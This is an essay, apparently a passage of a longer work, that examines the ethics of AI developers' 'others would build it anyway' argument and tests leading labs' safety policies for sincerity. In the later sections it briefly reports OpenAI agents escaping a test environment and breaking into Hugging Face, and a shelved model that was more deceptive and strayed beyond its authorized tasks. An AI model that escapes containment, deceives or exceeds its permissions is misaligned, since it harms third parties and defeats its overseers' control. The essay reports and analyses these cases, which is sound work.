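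Glover also describes a hundred armed bandits who come upon a hundred villagers eating lunch. Each bandit takes a different villager's beans. Later, troubled by what they have done, the bandits each take a single bean from every plate instead. Each can now say that he has harmed nobody, because nobody can notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that harms too small to notice still count, as fractions of a noticeable harm.

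That answers the bandits' argument but not the scientist's. If a bandit stays home, the villagers keep a hundred beans, but the weapons still get made if the scientist turns down the job. Glover looked for less direct effects of taking the job, such as contributing to a climate in which people stop caring about what they do. Green thinks Glover should also have considered the public rule that such conduct creates.

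Derek Parfit gave a more direct answer in 1984. He imagined a thousand torturers who each used to torture one victim. Now each presses a button that slightly increases the current to all thousand victims. No single press makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse, but together the presses leave the victims in as much agony as before. Parfit thought it obvious that the torturers are still acting wrongly. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. In his view, the group responsible is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

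Suppose five companies are racing and any one of them could cause a catastrophe alone. The danger remains even if four of them drop out. The smallest group that could have prevented it is all five, so on Parfit's account all five are responsible, and none can excuse itself by pointing out that the other four would have carried on. This is a strong reply to a developer who relies only on the replacement premise.

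It is a weaker reply to one who also relies on the comparative premise. A torturer who presses his button does nobody any good. The developer says that the danger is smaller because she is there, as if a torturer had taken the job in order to turn the current down.

### George the chemist

Bernard Williams described someone very like her in 1973. George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague replies that the work will go on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who will pursue the research more zealously. Taking the job would therefore do some good, besides supporting George's family.

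A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, will tell George to take the job. The same reasoning gives the AI developer her best case. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 10% if she stays out and 9% if she takes part. With about 8 billion people alive, taking part saves 80 million lives on average. On this view, if she stays out because she doesn't want to be involved in something so dangerous, she puts keeping her own hands clean ahead of other people's lives. She is therefore obliged to take part, not just permitted to.

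Williams objected that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what other people will do if we don't act. He also thought a person's deepest commitments are part of who he is, so we can't expect George to drop his whenever a zealous rival changes which choice would have the better outcome. If he had to, how he should spend his life would depend on what the least scrupulous chemist in the country was willing to do.

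The point about commitments applies to people who don't want to build the technology, and many AI developers do want to. An engineer who loves her work and is getting rich from it would not sacrifice her integrity by continuing. But the point about responsibility still applies to her. If her system causes the catastrophe, it will be something she did, even if a rival's system would probably have done the same a year later.

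Williams didn't think that this kind of responsibility always outweighs the results. In his other case, a captain in a South American town is about to shoot twenty captives, but offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visiting botanist, shoots one himself. Williams thought that Jim should probably accept. Green worries more than Williams that accepting would encourage people to make more such threats, because they would learn that the threats work. An AI company that always speeds up when a rival threatens to overtake it may similarly teach its rivals that threats work.

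So even a leading opponent of consequentialism allows that someone may do a terrible thing when enough lives depend on it. If the developer's figures are right, far more lives depend on her than on Jim. But her case lacks a detail found in Jim's, where the captives understand the offer and are begging him to take it.

### People who never entered the race

A new shop may ruin the one next door, and we accept this partly because both owners chose to go into business. Boxers and racing cyclists also accept risks from each other. In an AI race, the competitors are a few companies and perhaps two governments, but the risk falls on people in every country, including children. Most of them haven't agreed to it and will receive little of the profit.

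This makes some of the usual excuses for competitors much weaker. Silver and Garofalo suggest that society may have no standing to blame firms for what they do under competitive pressure, since society set up the market that way and benefits from it. That argument may partly apply to an American who votes for cheap goods and light regulation, but a farmer in Bangladesh did not design the American technology industry. If an AI developer tells him that competition forced her to risk his life, he can reasonably ask why that should excuse her.

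Government officials, as well as companies, might decide on his behalf. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials in an AI race could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they saw falling behind a rival as unacceptable. Those officials would at least answer to their own citizens, but not to the citizens of his country.

The developer's best answer is that people would agree to her taking part if they understood the situation. Suppose a gang is about to force a dangerous operation on an unwilling man, and a better surgeon can't stop the gang but could operate in place of its surgeon. The man doesn't consent to the operation, but he would surely rather have her than the gang's surgeon, and it would be odd to say that she wrongs him by operating. In the same way, if the developer lowers everybody's risk of death from 10% to 9%, everybody has a reason to want her in the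 race.

I think most people would find this persuasive as far as it goes.

It depends, though, on her making each person safer, and developers often mean something else by a better outcome. A developer might think that taking part raises the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 11%, but is worth it because a democracy would then control the technology. Many Americans might accept that trade. The farmer in Bangladesh would face a greater chance of dying so that one foreign power could prevail over another, and he may not care enough about which one prevails to accept the added risk. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), which discusses a company that mistreats a simulated human mind for the greater good, points out that people have committed many atrocities against outsiders to benefit their own group. That history is a good reason to require a strong justification for such trades.

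The surgeon's case also changes if she belongs to the gang holding the patient down. He can then prefer her to the other surgeon and still demand that they all let him go. Similarly, an AI developer may be making people safer than her rivals would, while belonging to the group that could remove the danger by stopping together. So the first four premises could show, at most, that she is permitted to build for as long as the others refuse to stop.

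### Would she accept the argument from a rival?

A developer can test her own reasoning by imagining that a competitor is using it. In *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, the philosopher Robert Hughes applies a test of this kind, taken from Kant, to businesses whose competitors break the law. Under his test, if endorsing the same reasoning in other people would defeat your own purposes, you shouldn't reason that way yourself.

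His main example is a business that evades tax because its competitors do, and it would otherwise be at an unfair disadvantage. Its principle is that one may violate other people's legal claims to money or property in order to avoid being a victim of unfairness. But tax evasion is unfair to the public. On the same principle, members of the public could shoplift from the business to even things up, and the business can't endorse that, because it needs people to respect its property. Hughes concludes that it must pay the tax even if it fails as a result. He admits that owners sometimes deceive themselves about whether they could survive honestly, and that sometimes they are right that they couldn't. His conclusion is the same in both cases. (He makes an exception for people who would literally die, such as domestic workers who can find no legal job that pays enough to live on.)

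The test works only if we state the reasoning in full. A polite person joining a line thinks "I will take the first place if nobody has got there before me", which anyone can endorse. If we shorten this to "I will take the first place", it seems to fail, because two people can't both be first. An AI developer is similarly entitled to include her conditions. Her principle is closer to "I may build dangerous AI if others will build it anyway and the danger is smaller with me involved" than to "I may endanger the world".

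The head of a Chinese laboratory could make the same argument about the Americans. If the developer dismisses it as an excuse, she has to explain how his case differs from hers. If she accepts it, she can't keep citing his decision to race as proof that he is reckless, because by her own standards he may be acting as responsibly as she is.

She could accept it without contradicting herself, as a boxer can accept that his opponent is entitled to hit him. But unlike the boxer, who is trying to win, she is supposed to be trying to prevent a catastrophe. The invented figures below give the risk of catastrophe in a case where two laboratories are somewhat safer than one because they catch each other's mistakes.

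| | He builds | He stays out |
|---|---|---|
| She builds | 9% | 10% |
| She stays out | 10% | 1% |

If he is going to build, she lowers the risk from 10% to 9% by building too, and the same is true for him. Each can therefore make the race argument correctly, yet together they produce a risk of 9% when they could have had 1%. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* calls the competitive rationale "perversely self-fulfilling" because companies that act on it create the competition they all fear, and they would have much less to fear if they all ignored it. The paper grants that this may not be decisive, since the ethics of technological races is difficult.

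In the table, "I will build whatever he does" fails the test because she can't want him to adopt it. "I will build only while he is building" does better, because if both adopt it, they can both stay out. But they can also both keep building forever, each truthfully saying that the other is still building, unless one of them offers to stop and gives the other a way to check.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* places a special burden on the leading company to avoid contributing to such a race. A company that is behind can at least say that it is responding to a competitor. When the leader says that others would do it anyway, some of those others may be building only because the leader is.

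## Do developers act as their argument requires?

An AI developer who says she builds only because her rivals do implies that she would act differently if they didn't. Outsiders can check this against what she does when a rival offers to slow down, or when a legislature proposes a rule for the whole industry. Joseph Rotblat gave evidence of this kind when he left the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany had given up on the bomb.

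A developer's conduct is evidence of its sincerity only if developers that race because their rivals do would behave differently from those that would race regardless. Suppose we think a company is equally likely to be either kind, and that the first kind has a 60% chance of signing a checkable promise to stop when its rivals stop, while the second has a 15% chance. If the company signs, our confidence in its sincerity should rise from 50% to 80%. If it refuses, our confidence should fall to 32%. But if the promise is so vague that either kind would readily sign it, we learn nothing from a signature.

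| Test | A developer who races only because rivals do should | A developer who would race regardless has reason to |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional restraint | Promise, in a form others can check, to stop if they stop | Promise nothing, or something vague |
| Common rules | Support rules that bind her rivals and herself | Oppose such rules, or support ones that mostly bind other people |
| Revision | Name in advance the evidence that would change her course, then act on it | Leave the evidence unnamed, or redefine it when it arrives |
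| Proportion | Take no more risk than the rivalry requires | Take extra risk whenever it pays |

These four tests check whether a company is sincere, not whether it is right about what China would do.

### Would they stop if the others stopped?

Anthropic comes closest to a written promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy contains two commitments that depend on rivals and could lead to a delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. First, if Anthropic has a significant lead, it promises to delay until it loses that lead or can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it promises to match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it does.

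If OpenAI, Google and the Chinese companies all stopped tomorrow, before any of them had a highly capable model, Anthropic would be in the lead and would have to hold back until it could argue convincingly that its model was safe. With a good safety argument it could carry on alone, so this isn't quite a promise to stop. If the rivals stopped after building highly capable models, but without good safety arguments, neither commitment would clearly apply.

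These commitments are no longer about a distant future. In an amended securities filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expects from future models. But Anthropic is the judge of what its rivals are doing, and it admits it will often lack the information to tell. One secretive competitor could keep the second commitment from ever applying.

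Rivals' conduct has gradually become more prominent in the policy. In the first edition (2023), Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly. In a footnote added in 2024, it said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, since its own contribution to the risk would then be small. The 2026 rewrite moved rivals' conduct into the main argument. So Anthropic slightly overstates the change when it writes that its previous policy applied "without regard to" what other developers did.

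OpenAI's best-known clause on rivals covers what happens if they become less careful, but includes no promise to do more if they become more careful. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, to state that it "may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause that month. The conditions make the clause less permissive than it first sounds, and outsiders could at least check whether OpenAI had announced an adjustment.

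OpenAI made a bolder promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. Anthropic would presumably describe itself in those words, and the two companies still compete. OpenAI can reply that its rival isn't close enough, or isn't the kind of project the charter meant, and nobody outside the company can prove otherwise.

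Google DeepMind also says, in the 2025 editions of its Frontier Safety Framework, that some precautions do society little good unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt them too. At Davos in January 2026, its co-founder Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. Someone who sincerely makes the race argument should give that answer, but giving it in an interview doesn't commit Google to anything.

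Leaders at the other two companies have called for coordination without quite promising to stop. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* describes a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organization that could slow the development of the most advanced AI when necessary. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) goes further and says OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". This doesn't depend on what rivals do, though OpenAI decides what is needed. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

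Neither company says rivals are its only reason for building AI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei, too, objects to a pause partly because of AI's benefits. Someone with these views could refuse a mutual pause without being a hypocrite. But they would then have to defend the risk by pointing to the benefits, and couldn't say that only their rivals keep them building.

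A promise to stop also needs a measurement that everyone accepts. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed "common limits" that developers would not cross until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He would base the limits partly on log-perplexity, which is roughly how badly a model predicts each token (a piece of text), on average, and which falls as prediction improves. But companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its models look closer to any fixed limit.

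For example, suppose two equally good models each have a total of 1,000 units of surprise over the same passage. A company that splits the passage into 1,250 tokens reports 0.8 per token, and a company that splits it into 1,600 reports about 0.63. If both had agreed not to go below 0.7, the second company would have broken the agreement, while the first could still improve its model. Dividing by the number of letters instead would fix this if both companies used the same text.

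Pachocki published OpenAI's own perplexity figures along with the proposal. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes him acknowledging that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Giving rivals useful information is better evidence of sincerity than calling for limits, because it requires a sacrifice.

A sincere company could still fail this test. It may refuse to promise to stop training if it can't verify that a Chinese laboratory has stopped too, because it could be left waiting while the laboratory secretly continues. An insincere company could pass by promising to stop only if everyone else does. Axios's *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying "We can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause". A company that expects the US government to keep saying this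 can offer to join a worldwide halt with little risk of having to stop.

A promise that named particular competitors would be harder to fake. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could each promise to suspend large training runs for three months if the other two did, with inspectors at all their data centers. Chinese developers would not be included, but the usual estimates put their best models more than three months behind. The companies could also learn whether inspections work.

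### Supporting rules that bind everyone

Obeying a rule doesn't put a company behind rivals that have to obey it too. So a developer that is reluctant to slow down because it fears doing so alone should welcome a good rule for everyone.

Anthropic does fairly well on this test. It endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, before it became law in September 2025. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called the following June for mandatory tests for risks including biological weapons and loss of control. In November, he proposed legal "speed limits" to prevent fully self-improving AI. These would restrict Anthropic itself, which has just said it met its own threshold for accelerating research.

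OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. In September 2026, Chris Lehane, who runs its global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI had supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and independent audits in a Massachusetts bill. OpenAI also wanted mandatory national rules for the few laboratories building the most capable systems, including its own.

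On the day Lehane's statement appeared, Axios quoted Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, on the "long history" of technology companies saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits, including in Massachusetts. Lehane's and Bores's accounts could both be true if OpenAI accepted one version of the bill after fighting another. One could check by comparing the amendments OpenAI asked for with the text it now supports.

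The money also complicates OpenAI's case. Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman has been the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbied against Bores when he ran for Congress, and that people consider Lehane a force behind it. An executive's donation isn't a decision by his company. Still, he spent real money opposing the sponsor of a law that his company says it supported. (Anthropic has entered politics too. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.)

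Lehane also endorsed four more California bills. As he describes them, SB 813 would set up a way to designate organizations that can assess AI risks, AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors, and AB 1864 would require companies that make synthetic genes or gene-synthesis equipment to screen orders. Only SB 1119, on chatbots for children and teenagers, would place direct obligations on a company for its AI products, and none of the four would limit how fast anyone trains a model. They may all be good laws, but supporting them puts OpenAI at little disadvantage in the race, so it is weak evidence about whether the company wants a way out of it.

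Google and OpenAI both asked the Trump administration in March 2025 for a federal approach that would override state AI laws. The request fits a sincere race argument, because a national rule binds more competitors than a state rule. It would also suit a company that expected Congress to pass nothing, and we can't tell from the request alone which motive Google had.

A sincere developer might oppose a law that slowed American companies, did little for safety and left foreign companies alone. Supporting a law doesn't prove sincerity either, since a rich company may want rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Axios predicted that Amodei's proposals would bring accusations that he was trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance. Anthropic partly answers this by asking regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, and Lehane would exempt startups altogether. But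 sparing smaller companies doesn't show whether the rules would slow down Anthropic or Lehane's company.

### Changing course on evidence

To pass the revision test, a company must say under what condition it would change course and what evidence would show that the condition had been met. Companies often do only the first. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince it, so outsiders can't tell whether the time to stop has come.

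Anthropic's original policy was more specific. PC Gamer quotes it as requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced its safety procedures. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, before it had ever had to pause while its rivals moved ahead. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that some earlier requirements also "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

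That looks like a failure, but if Anthropic had become convinced that others would not follow it, a sincere race argument would have led it to the same change. According to Mowshowitz, government action had been painfully slow, so the company may have learned that the help it hoped for wasn't coming. But in the 2024 footnote, Anthropic had already said it might loosen its safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The rewrite rests instead on a forecast, which outsiders can't check as they could check whether a rival had passed a threshold.

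OpenAI names thresholds in advance. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires it to sufficiently minimize the risks of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area before releasing it, and to have sufficient safeguards for a model with "Critical" capability even during development. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated company network, and said this supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both in cybersecurity. OpenAI has released both. Crossing the Critical threshold therefore required more safeguards but did not require OpenAI to stop, and OpenAI decided whether the safeguards were sufficient. Google DeepMind works in a similar way. Since September 2025, its safety reviews have also covered large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research, but a review can end in approval.

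Companies also revise their plans after unexpected accidents. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some of its training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said on a podcast that the world might have to pace AI development. OpenAI's pause wasn't a response to a rival's pause, which is a good sign. It would be better evidence if OpenAI had said beforehand that such a breach would lead to a pause.

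Individual employees can change course more completely. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 because he didn't want to contribute to a race between his company and OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with him about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Hubinger stayed, but that doesn't show that he is insincere. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best, and someone who thinks a careful company lowers the risk has a reason to remain at one. It would still be useful to know what would make him leave.

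Companies sometimes rewrite a threshold because the old one was bad. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that it would not count AI-driven research as crossing the threshold if that research merely kept overall progress from slowing down. It says, plausibly, that the threshold has been hard to define in practice. A critic who treated every such edit as an attempt to avoid a commitment would wrongly accuse some honest companies. An edit is less suspicious if it was made before anyone had seen the test results.

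The opposite mistake is to praise a company for naming evidence that it never expects to see. The promise "We will stop if all our safety researchers resign" can be checked, but it will probably never require the company to do anything.

### No more risk than the rivalry requires

Even if rivalry forces a company to build dangerous AI, it may not force every shortcut the company takes. Late or missing safety reports are an example. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its model card, which summarizes a model's abilities and safety tests, only weeks later. Google explained that the first release was experimental. The next month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Both explanations might be reasonable, but neither appeals to the race, and finishing a report on time was very unlikely to let China win it.

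Anthropic has a clause that almost states the test. If a competitor adopts a precaution that significantly reduces the main risks, and Anthropic could do the same at comparable or lower cost, Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to match the result. Rivalry can't prevent a company from taking a precaution that its rival already takes. But Anthropic adds that it will not necessarily delay development or release to catch up.

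The companies' reasons for staying at the front raise a harder problem, because a company whose only aim was to keep others from racing alone might settle for second or third place. Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the rest. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He believes this works better for the leading company, but concedes that leading also speeds up the field. In a footnote he says the strategy still works to some extent from behind, so by his own account Anthropic could get some of the benefit with less acceleration.

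Pachocki makes a similar argument about self-improving AI. He writes that OpenAI directs its research toward it because this is "the only way to remain at the frontier", though he doesn't think researchers should collectively accelerate AI research greatly. This is a very pure form of the race argument. On September 6, 2026, the day his essay appeared, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". He also gives another reason to train smarter models quickly, which is to build defenses against other people's AI. That would justify speed in making defensive tools, and perhaps less speed elsewhere.

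The clearest recent example of restraint comes from Anthropic. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that on November 30 Amodei announced the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would have to steal to copy it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. It evidently didn't need to start pretraining in November to keep up. The delay is evidence that Anthropic tries to keep its risks proportionate, and that the race left it more room to slow down than "no company can slow down alone" suggests.

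Outsiders can easily misjudge this test because they can't see how close rivals are. A company that appears to be three months ahead may know that a competitor has a stronger model it hasn't released, or may sincerely believe this and be wrong, as American intelligence agencies were about Soviet missiles. A company can also look more restrained than it is. If it is short of chips, it could describe an unavoidable wait as a precaution. A reckless company might take every easy precaution that journalists notice while skipping the harder ones.

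### Models that stayed in the laboratory

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In late September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the model. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

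OpenAI had a finished product, strong competitors and a planned release date, and chose not to go ahead. This counts against "we have no choice" if a developer uses the phrase to excuse releasing an unsafe model. OpenAI also did roughly what a company should do under the revision test, since it applied a standard to a result and gave up a release.

But a company with no concern for the public might have done the same. Customers don't want an assistant that deceives them or goes beyond its instructions, so the model may have been a bad product. A model that customers would love but that was dangerous mainly to other people would be a better test. OpenAI's loss was also limited, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

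Two months later, Mills (2026) reported a larger argument in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources who knew of debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow the company's releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

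If everyone at these companies believed they had no choice, there would be little to debate. The employees who want training to stop evidently think stopping is possible, and they know a good deal about their companies' position. But they could be wrong about what rivals would do next, and the companies might continue training even after hearing all the objections.

Releasing a model is also a separate decision from building one. A company that keeps its best model to itself gives up sales, but can still use it to write code, run experiments and train a successor. It may even pull further ahead, because competitors can't study the model. So a company could stop releasing its strongest models and still race as hard as before. Anthropic's spokesperson made part of this point to Mills, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in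 training.

A delay in training is therefore more relevant than a delay in release to the claim that competition forces companies to keep building. Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face breach show that a leading company can stop some training for a while without waiting for its rivals to agree, but neither shows that it could stop for a year. A company that wanted to find out could announce a longer pause, invite its rivals to join, and say in advance when it would resume if they didn't.
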